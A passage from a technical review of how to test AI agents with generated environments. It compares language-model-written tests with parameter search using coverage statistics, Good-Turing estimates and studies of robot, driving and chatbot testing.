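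Generator A covers more cells and more kinds of failure than generator B. If the agent has ten kinds of failure in total, A covers 40% of them and B covers 30%. But a tester who can run only ten tests would learn far more from B, which reveals nearly all of its three kinds almost immediately, while A usually reveals none in ten tests.

A's lead is also fragile. If two of its failures turn out to have the same cause, A and B tie at three kinds each. If 4% of A's tests are impossible, even a perfect agent would fail four of them. B's kinds are easier to trust because each has 20 examples, although a fault in B's generator could also repeat 20 times.

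The totals also don't show whether A and B found the same weaknesses. Together they may have found as few as four kinds or as many as seven. If they found seven, running both generators is better than choosing the one with the higher score.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Nobody knows in advance how many kinds of failure an agent has, so failure coverage usually lacks its denominator. A tester can still estimate the chance that another test will show something new. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, is

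chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n,

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure appeared once each in 100 independent tests, the next test has about a 12% chance of showing a new kind.

To see why, imagine shuffling the 100 tests and looking at the last one. It is equally likely to be any of them, and 12 of them each show a kind of failure that no other test shows. The last test therefore has a 12% chance of showing a kind of failure not seen in the first 99, and the 101st test has almost the same chance of showing a new kind.

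For Generator A, the estimate is 4 ÷ 100, or 4%. For Generator B, it is zero, since every kind appeared 20 times.

A hundred tests give only a rough estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error can be as large as about 0.61 ÷ n, where n is the number of tests. With 100 tests, that is an error of about eight percentage points, so in the least favourable case the true value behind a 12% estimate could easily be 4% or 20%.

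The formula also assumes that each test shows at most one kind of failure. If the 12 rare kinds came from only three tests, four from each, the chance that the next test shows anything new is nearer 3%, and 0.12 is instead the expected number of new kinds per test. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) therefore counts the tests that contain a rare kind instead of the rare kinds themselves. On real software, this reduced the typical error to about a fifth. With the ordinary estimate, testers would have wasted seven times as much time before deciding to stop.

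Broken levels inflate the estimate too. *NOVA* (2026) points out that Good-Turing covers everything a generator may produce, including invalid outputs. If 8 of the 12 rare failures come from impossible levels, only 4% of the next tests should show a new kind of real failure.

The estimate applies only to the generator that wrote the tests. Generator B's estimate of zero means that more tests from B will probably repeat the same three kinds, but generator A may already have found others. If B never writes a level that requires a key, its estimate can fall to zero even if the agent can't use one. Böhme limits the fuzzer's estimate in the same way. After a week, the fuzzer had found an estimated 99.7% of the paths it could ever reach from its starting files, not of all the paths in the program.

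The shuffling argument fails for an adaptive search, because earlier tests influence later ones and their order therefore matters. Suppose an agent fails a single level that requires a key, and the search then writes 20 variations on it. The failure is no longer rare, so the estimated chance of finding something new falls. But the search is now writing levels it would rarely have written before, perhaps with two keys or a false key, and the actual chance may have risen.

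Böhme's fuzzer had a jump of this kind. After ten minutes it had run 70.5% of the image library's code. The statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the real figure was 83.3%. Böhme still found that estimates of the number of paths were reasonably accurate. However, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates substantially understated the risk of finding another error, and that a tester might have to run the search orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of safety.

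COvolve, DiCode and OMNI-EPIC all generate new levels in response to earlier ones, so the simple estimate doesn't apply to their runs. A tester could freeze the generator at the end of a search, stop giving it new results, and draw new independent tests. The estimate would then be valid for the frozen generator, but not for the search that produced it.

### Do language models repeat themselves?

A generator that keeps returning to a few ideas would miss most of the environments it could express. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much language models' answers vary when many answers are acceptable. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted the answers to vectors and measured their similarity. The average similarity among a model's 50 answers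 to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned the same sentence. Min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, helped only partly, and 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

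These figures overstate the repetition, because two answers to the same request are bound to have something in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. After allowing for this, they still found some excess similarity, but much less than the original threshold suggests.

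Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which metaphors about time had appeared to form two groups on a two-dimensional map, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They found one dominant comparison and many rarer ones. OMNI-EPIC's cell coverage also flattens text to two dimensions, so it could hide rare ideas in the same way, and those may be the ones a tester most wants.

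Counting words avoids the problem with vectors. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models a word-association task that tests divergent thinking, the ability to produce varied ideas. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. This is the clearest evidence of repetition in this section, though naming words is a much simpler task than writing an environment.

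The similarity may have several causes. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces it back to base models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. It also cites Yun and colleagues (2025), who found that structured formatting templates sharply reduce variety. This matters for environment generators, which usually ask for a fixed structure, such as EnvGen's blank template or OMNI-EPIC's set of standard functions. None of these measurements was made directly on environments, so they give good reason to expect repetition in generated tests but don't show how much there is.

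### Can a generator be made more varied?

The most common remedy is to show the model what it has already written, as OMNI-EPIC does with its archive. But OMNI-EPIC finds similar tasks by comparing their text. The nutritionist and engineer tasks might seem unrelated, so the models that propose and judge tasks would not receive both together and could not detect that they require the same behaviour. An archive of the agent's trajectories or failures would catch more of these repeats, but it would require running the agent before deciding which levels to keep.

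Alternating between several language models may add less variety than hoped, because different models gave such similar answers. Changing the models themselves has had small effects so far. *CreativityNeuro*, which adjusts a model's weights, reduced repetition within and between models by 2.4% to 6.3% on tasks with longer answers.

AgentGen varies its environments by changing the prompt. For each environment, it picks a random text from LIMA, a varied collection of instructions and answers, and asks GPT-4 to write one related to that text. A text titled "How to boost your diet with peanut butter powder?" led to an environment about a nutritionist. Hu and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the same prompt would have produced almost the same environment each time. Nearly all the variety therefore had to come from changes in the prompt.

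The method produced 592 environments. In a sample of 100 descriptions, the average similarity was 0.176 on a scale where 1 means that two texts use the same distinctive words in the same proportions. Random texts clearly produce varied subjects, but they may add little variety in behaviour, because a recipe and a machine part can still lead to the same four steps. The similarity measure compares only words, so it would not detect this repetition.

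The recipe environment also has a fault that no measure of variety would reveal. In its code, drafting a recipe drains the computer's battery, finalising the recipe requires a charged computer, and no action recharges the battery, so an agent that drafts a recipe can never finalise it. A collection can look more varied than it is if some of its environments are partly unusable.

Training on AgentGen's environments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate from 6% to 16% on three benchmarks written in different programming languages from the training tasks. Hu and colleagues compared this model with untrained models and with models trained on other data. Their main experiments don't include a model trained on environments generated without the random texts, so they don't show whether the gain came from the inspiration method in particular.

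**Explicit diversity objectives.** A generator can also search for variety directly. DIVA, by Costales and Nikolaidis, sorts levels into a grid by features that people choose. For racing tracks, these include how much the track bends in total and where the bends lie. DIVA repeatedly changes the parameters of existing levels and keeps the new levels that fill empty cells. It calculates the features from the level itself, so it can examine many levels without running the agent.

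DIVA found varied levels even in spaces where nearly all random parameter settings produced similar ones. Its agents outperformed those trained with prioritised replay and ACCEL, although both methods received more simulator experience. In a simulated chemistry game, all three methods used about the same number of distinct parameter settings, but only DIVA's settings produced the variety of stones the agent needed to learn from.

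However, the features have to suit the task. When Costales and Nikolaidis gave DIVA a slightly unsuitable grid for the racing tracks, they had to add prioritised replay to match its earlier performance. DIVA also needs examples of the feature values the agent will face later, which a tester looking for unexpected situations may not have. Choosing the features by hand also brings back some of the limits of a hand-parameterised space, because a generator rewarded for varying the bends in a track gets no reward for adding ice.

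## Do model-written tests find failures that parameter search misses?

The clearest way to find out is to test the same agent with both model-written tests and parameter search. Several studies have nearly done this, but in most of them the language model only chose settings from a fixed list, or the parameter search was weak. The language models often found more failures, or found the first one sooner. These comparisons don't establish that language models find kinds of failure a good parameter search would miss.

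### GPT-4o against an even spread of settings

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in five tasks with AIProbe, which also determines whether the agent or the environment caused a failure. A person first writes a file listing everything that can vary, with a range for each item. For a maze with lava, the file covers the grid size and the number and positions of lava tiles. AIProbe then draws values by Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts every range into equal slices and draws from each slice, so no part of any single range goes untested.

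A planner attempts the same tasks with the same actions as the agent, but without using the agent's policy or being given the rules in advance. It runs sequences of actions in the simulator to find where they lead. To set the length of a sequence, it divides each coordinate into 100 bins and adds up the distances to the goal. In a 32×32 grid, a start at (32, 23) and a goal at (13, 2) are 59 bins apart in one direction and 65 in the other, so the planner tries random sequences of 124 actions. It then measures the distance again from where each sequence ended, and backs up if it stepped in lava. If this search fails, a breadth-first search, which tries shorter plans first, checks that the task is impossible.

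AIProbe records an agent error when the planner reaches the goal and the agent doesn't, and an environment error when no plan exists. The method needs a simulator that always responds to the same actions in the same way, which ruled out the two-legged walker. The planner can also run out of time, as it did on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks in the game Flappy Bird.

For the comparison, GPT-4o received a description of the agent and its abilities and wrote 10,000 configurations in which the agent would probably fail. The table shows failures by the standard version of each agent. State coverage is the share of possible combinations that the tests reached, with each range divided into bins.

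| Task | Failures, AIProbe's sampling | Failures, GPT-4o | GPT-4o's coverage relative to AIProbe's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 483 | 4,890 | 1% |
| Three agents sharing a space | 139 | 137 | 100% |
| Two-legged walker | 7,880 | 8,101 | 80% |
| Flappy Bird | 1,238 | 7,885 | 62% |
| Lava maze | 6,815 | 8,793 | 107% |

GPT-4o produced more failures than AIProbe's sampling in four of the five tasks and lower coverage in three. Its lead in Flappy Bird is doubtful, because another table in the paper lists 7,992 failures for AIProbe's sampling there, slightly more than GPT-4o's total.

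The totals also mix agent errors with impossible tasks, which probably reverses the result in the lava maze. The standard agent solved all of AIProbe's mazes except 6,815 that were impossible, so GPT-4o's higher total probably means that it wrote more impossible mazes. Mehta and colleagues also tested an agent that couldn't detect lava. It failed 9,467 of GPT-4o's mazes, only 674 more than the standard agent did. In AIProbe's mazes, the planner attributed 2,138 failures to the flawed agent. If the standard agent also failed only impossible mazes in GPT-4o's set, AIProbe's even sampling exposed the flaw about three times as often as GPT-4o did.

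The aircraft task is better evidence for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's total was ten times AIProbe's, and only about 25 of AIProbe's 10,000 aircraft tasks were impossible. But GPT-4o may have started some aircraft so close together that no manoeuvre could prevent a collision, and the published totals don't separate those cases.

GPT-4o also couldn't leave the parameter space. Mehta and colleagues asked it for configurations and describe no step in which it wrote code, so it had the same role as GPT-4 in EnvGen. A parameter search could in principle have found every failure that GPT-4o found. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing levels from the same space, and only GPT-4o's levels were chosen to make the agent fail.

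### How far can a good parameter search go?

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a much stronger search, Q-DEG. It tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Q-DEG keeps the instruction fixed and varies 25 numbers that describe the scene: the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of the table and its reflections.

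An evolutionary method called CMA-ES draws eight scenes at a time from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the scenes that score well. Some scenes no longer fit the instruction, so an optimiser repairs them with the smallest change that works. For example, if the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate but the two are far apart, the optimiser moves them just close enough to be next to each other. Q-DEG then subtracts a penalty for the size of the repair.

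The robot attempts each scene four times. Q-DEG records the activity in the model's last hidden layer before it chooses its first movements, which Zhao and colleagues call its "first impression" of the scene. It compresses this activity to two numbers, which place the scene in one of 10,000 cells in an archive. Each cell has a threshold t that starts at zero. Leaving aside the repair penalty, a scene with failure rate f scores

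f − t,

and the threshold then rises to 0.9t + 0.1 max(f, t). The first scene in a cell with a failure rate of 0.75 scores 0.75, and a second one like it scores 0.68. After 20 of them, the next scores only 0.09, so CMA-ES does better by looking elsewhere. When the search stalls, it restarts from the hardest scene in one of the occupied cells.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random scenes close to the standard ones and with CMA-ES searching only for failures. Each method had 3,200 robot attempts, enough for 800 scenes, and all three used the same repair step. Every method found hundreds of scenes in which the robot sometimes failed. For two of the three robot models, plain CMA-ES found about as many of these scenes as Q-DEG, but they clustered around a few arrangements. For π0.5, the hardest model to make fail, Q-DEG found more failing scenes, and they were more varied.

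They then trained each robot model on its own successes in the scenes each method found. The table shows the mean success rate across the standard tasks and three held-out sets of failing scenes, one from each method.

| Robot model | No extra training | Random scenes | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
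| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG's scenes were the most useful for all three models, although its lead over CMA-ES on π0.5 was small. Zhao and colleagues also report that training on Q-DEG's scenes helped a real robot arm move to the correct bowl more consistently.

Q-DEG gives a score of zero to any scene that the robot fails in all four attempts. This helps with training, because such a scene may be impossible and provides no success to learn from, but it would make the search worse at testing. If the robot fails a solvable scene 90% of the time, it has about a two-in-three chance of failing all four attempts, so the search tends to ignore the most serious weaknesses. Some of the failures it does count may also be due to bad luck, since π0.5 succeeds 98.4% of the time in the standard scenes and about 6% of those would still show a failure in four attempts.

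Zhao and colleagues measured variety by comparing pictures of the scenes, so they don't show how many different causes the robot's failures had. Q-DEG is also limited to scenes it can make by changing the 25 numbers. It can move the bowl or darken the room, but it can't put a pair of scissors on a laptop, as the safety tests with Google's Veo world model did.

### More failures can mean less variety

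*DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) divides the parameter space into small regions and counts the tests and failures in each. While failures are frequent, the search makes small changes to promising earlier tests. When failures become rare, it moves to untested regions, usually ones next to regions where the agent has failed often. The method needs no information from inside the agent, and the paper tests it on five agents, including two that drive cars.

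DiCriTest found an average of 56% more failures than MDPFuzz, an established search that mutates earlier tests. Much of this difference comes from one driving agent, and the average over the other four is 24%. Random sampling found the fewest failures in all three tasks where Chu and colleagues tried it, but it covered the most regions in two of them. In the aircraft task, DiCriTest found 973 failures in 135 regions, while random sampling found about 360 in 303 regions. A developer who wants many examples of a few weaknesses would prefer DiCriTest, but the random tests may have exposed more weaknesses.

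*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compared several methods, including one designed to find varied tests, from the same quality-diversity family as Q-DEG. That method found many failures, but after finding one it concentrated on small changes to it, so its tests had little variety. Showing that a language model beats one parameter search therefore doesn't show that it can beat parameter search in general.

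### Language models and parameter search in driving

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models may choose better tests. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) used GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini to search for collisions in the driving simulator CARLA. GPT-5-nano writes each scenario as six pairs of numbers for each of two other cars. Each pair sets a speed and one of eight positions around the car under test. GPT-5-mini reads the recent results and gives new advice when the search stops making progress.

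The Teach-to-Crash paper compares its method with two others on the same map. PAFOT, a genetic algorithm, searches the same grid of positions as Teach-to-Crash. ChatScene uses a language model to assemble scenarios from fragments of code in Scenic, a programming language for describing driving scenes. Teach-to-Crash caused a collision in 90.8% of its scenarios, compared with 79.1% for PAFOT and 64.0% for ChatScene. PAFOT found more collisions per hour of simulated driving than Teach-to-Crash (179 against 136), but its results varied much more between runs.

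This comparison is unusual because it includes both a language model that chooses parameters and one that writes code. It doesn't show that writing code is worse, because Teach-to-Crash adapts to the simulator's results and ChatScene never receives them. The parameter search was also weaker than it could have been, because PAFOT looks only for danger. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include a search that looks for variety.

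The count of different failures is hard to use because nearly every collision counts as a new failure. The paper reports an average of 404 distinct failure clusters per run, but a run had only about 408 collisions. The measure compares the positions and speeds in the scenarios, which allow about 10²¹ combinations even after rounding the speeds, so two scenarios can easily differ by this measure when the car crashes for the same reason.

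Many of the collisions may not have been the car's fault. Ghazal and colleagues call a collision avoidable if, at any point in the two seconds before it, the car had five metres of free space to one side or enough distance to stop. About 60% of the collisions were avoidable by this rough rule, the best result of the three methods.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, come closer to counting kinds of failure. They tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, recorded only collisions that the tested car caused, and sorted these into types by how the vehicles moved. Their own method is a parameter search that sets the speed and lane changes of the surrounding cars second by second. It first looks for conflicts, where two vehicles reach the same spot within three seconds of each other, then adjusts the surrounding cars' movements to turn those conflicts into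 collisions.

LeGEND, the competing method, uses a language model to turn reports of real accidents into scenario descriptions, then searches over their details. Each method had 1,600 search steps.

| | Parameter search | LeGEND |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 178 | 110 |
| Types of collision | 13 | 11 |
| Steps to the first collision | 20 | 11 |

LeGEND started faster, perhaps because the accident reports gave it dangerous situations to begin from, but the parameter search found slightly more types in the end. These totals don't show how many of LeGEND's 11 types, if any, the parameter search missed. Chen and colleagues note that LeGEND might do better with more varied accident reports.

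The choice of parameter search mattered more than the difference between these two methods. On a straight road, AV-Fuzzer, an older search that tries to bring vehicles as close together as possible, found 302 collisions of only 5 types. The new search found 310 collisions of 11 types on the same road. It found 7 types when Chen and colleagues removed the stage that looks for conflicts, and 4 when they also replaced its targeted changes with random ones. A language model that found 8 types would therefore beat AV-Fuzzer but not the full search.

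*Bug2Scenario* (2026) compares two levels of freedom for language models that write test scenarios. Six models wrote new scenarios based on 30 known driving failures. In one version, the model received an analysis of the failure's cause and had to preserve that cause. In the other, it received only a summary and a fault label. Each version produced 180 scenarios. The freer version led to 15 failures of a different kind from the original, compared with 10 for the stricter version, but 87 of its scenarios ended without a failure or didn't finish, compared with 78. More freedom may therefore bring more variety and more wasted scenarios, but both differences are small enough to be chance. The comparison also didn't include parameter search.

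### Fewer failures but more kinds

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) used more than a million tests to measure the trade-off between number and variety. They tested chatbots for unsafe answers, and also tested assistants, some from BMW, that recommend places to drivers or control functions of a car.

Each test starts as a list of features, such as a bar, Italian food, a rating of 4 and a polite tone, which a language model turns into a request. An evolutionary search chooses the features, so this is a parameter search in which the language model only supplies the wording. The search builds on an earlier version that looks only for failures. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier version exposed an average of 2.5 times as many failures as the existing methods they tried.

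The newer versions also reward tests that differ from the failures already in an archive, and regularly replace tests that the system passes. STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random, while STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one least like anything in the archive.

To compare how varied each method's failures were, Sorokin and colleagues pooled all the failures and grouped them by the similarity of their requests and responses. They then drew the same number of failures from each method and measured what share of the groups each sample covered.

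| Method | Failures, BMW navigation assistant | Groups covered, same assistant | Groups covered, average of all five systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELLAR, failures only | 196 | 94% | 72% |
| STELLAR-D | 143 | 98% | 77% |
| STELLAR-DS | 147 | 99% | 78% |
| Random | 125 | 94% | 78% |

The searches that rewarded variety found fewer failures than the original STELLAR but covered more groups. On average, random sampling covered as many groups as the best of these searches, although it usually found fewer failures.

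Drawing equal samples makes the comparison fair in one way, but it doesn't show how many kinds of failure each method finds with its whole budget. When the chatbot was GPT-OSS-120B, STELLAR found an average of 155 failures and random sampling found 21. After Sorokin and colleagues cut both sets to the same small size, STELLAR covered 25% of the groups and random sampling covered 54%. But a tester who ran STELLAR would have all 155 failures, which could include more kinds than the 21 from random sampling. A comparison should therefore report the kinds found both with the whole budget and in equal samples.

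The failure labels also contain errors. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments on the navigation task scored an F1 of 0.71 against human ratings, where 1 is perfect. But Sorokin and colleagues removed one important source of false failures for the navigation assistants by discarding failures where no place in the data could have satisfied the request.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

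A fair comparison would test one finished agent, in one engine, with at least four sources of tests:

- random sampling from a fixed list of parameters;
- a search over the same list that rewards both failures and variety, like Q-DEG;
- a language model that chooses values from the list;
- the same language model writing code.

Comparing parameter search with a language model that chooses parameter values would show which is better at picking levels from a fixed space. Comparing the same language model when it chooses values and when it writes code would show whether writing code adds anything. The model would need the same information about the agent and the same results after each round in both cases. Otherwise, the benefit of reading the agent's program, as COvolve's environment designer can, could be mistaken for a benefit of writing code.

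The existing studies already supply most of the parts.

| Study | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | A planner that identifies impossible tasks, and a language model choosing parameter values | A language model writing code, and a count of kinds of failure for GPT-4o |
| Zhao and colleagues | A strong parameter search, equal budgets and the same repair step for every method | A language model generating tests |
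| Ghazal and colleagues | A parameter search, a language model using the same grid, and another assembling code | A search that seeks variety, and feedback for the model that assembles code |
| Chen and colleagues | Equal numbers of steps, with failures sorted by how the vehicles moved | A direct test of writing code, separate from the accident reports |
| Sorokin and colleagues | Pooled failures, grouped together and compared in equal samples | A language model that chooses what to test |

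Each source of tests should get the same number of attempts by the agent. The report should also state how much compute each source used, including compute spent on tests that never ran. About 40% of the programs generated in DiCode crashed. Crashes like these matter much more when the agent's attempts take little compute, because generating the failed programs then makes up a larger share of the total.

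Every test should go through the same solvability check, which should label a test "undecided" when it can't settle the question. AIProbe's planner ran out of time on most Flappy Bird tasks, and a level with newly invented rules could be just as hard to check. Discarding undecided levels would remove many of the most original tests, but keeping them all could fill the results with unsolvable ones. A stronger agent or a person could attempt a random sample of the undecided levels to estimate how many are solvable.

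The people or software sorting failures into kinds shouldn't know whether a model-written test or parameter search found each one. Removing the labels isn't enough, because generated code often has a recognisable style. It would be safer to group recordings of what the agent did, as Chen and colleagues did with vehicle movements, and then run sibling tasks to check the suspected causes.

Comparing one run of each source of tests would produce many false differences. Suppose two sources each provoke a rare failure once in every 500 tests. In a run of 800 independent tests, each has about an 80% chance of finding it, so there is a 32% chance that only one source finds the failure, even though both are equally good at finding it. With five runs of each, the chance that either source misses the failure every time is less than one in a thousand.

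The last step is to try to reproduce each kind of failure that only the generated code exposed by setting the original parameters by hand. If that works, the search missed a failure that its parameter space contained; otherwise, the space was too narrow. In that case, the researchers could add the missing parameter and rerun the search to see whether the language model had contributed more than the idea for that parameter.
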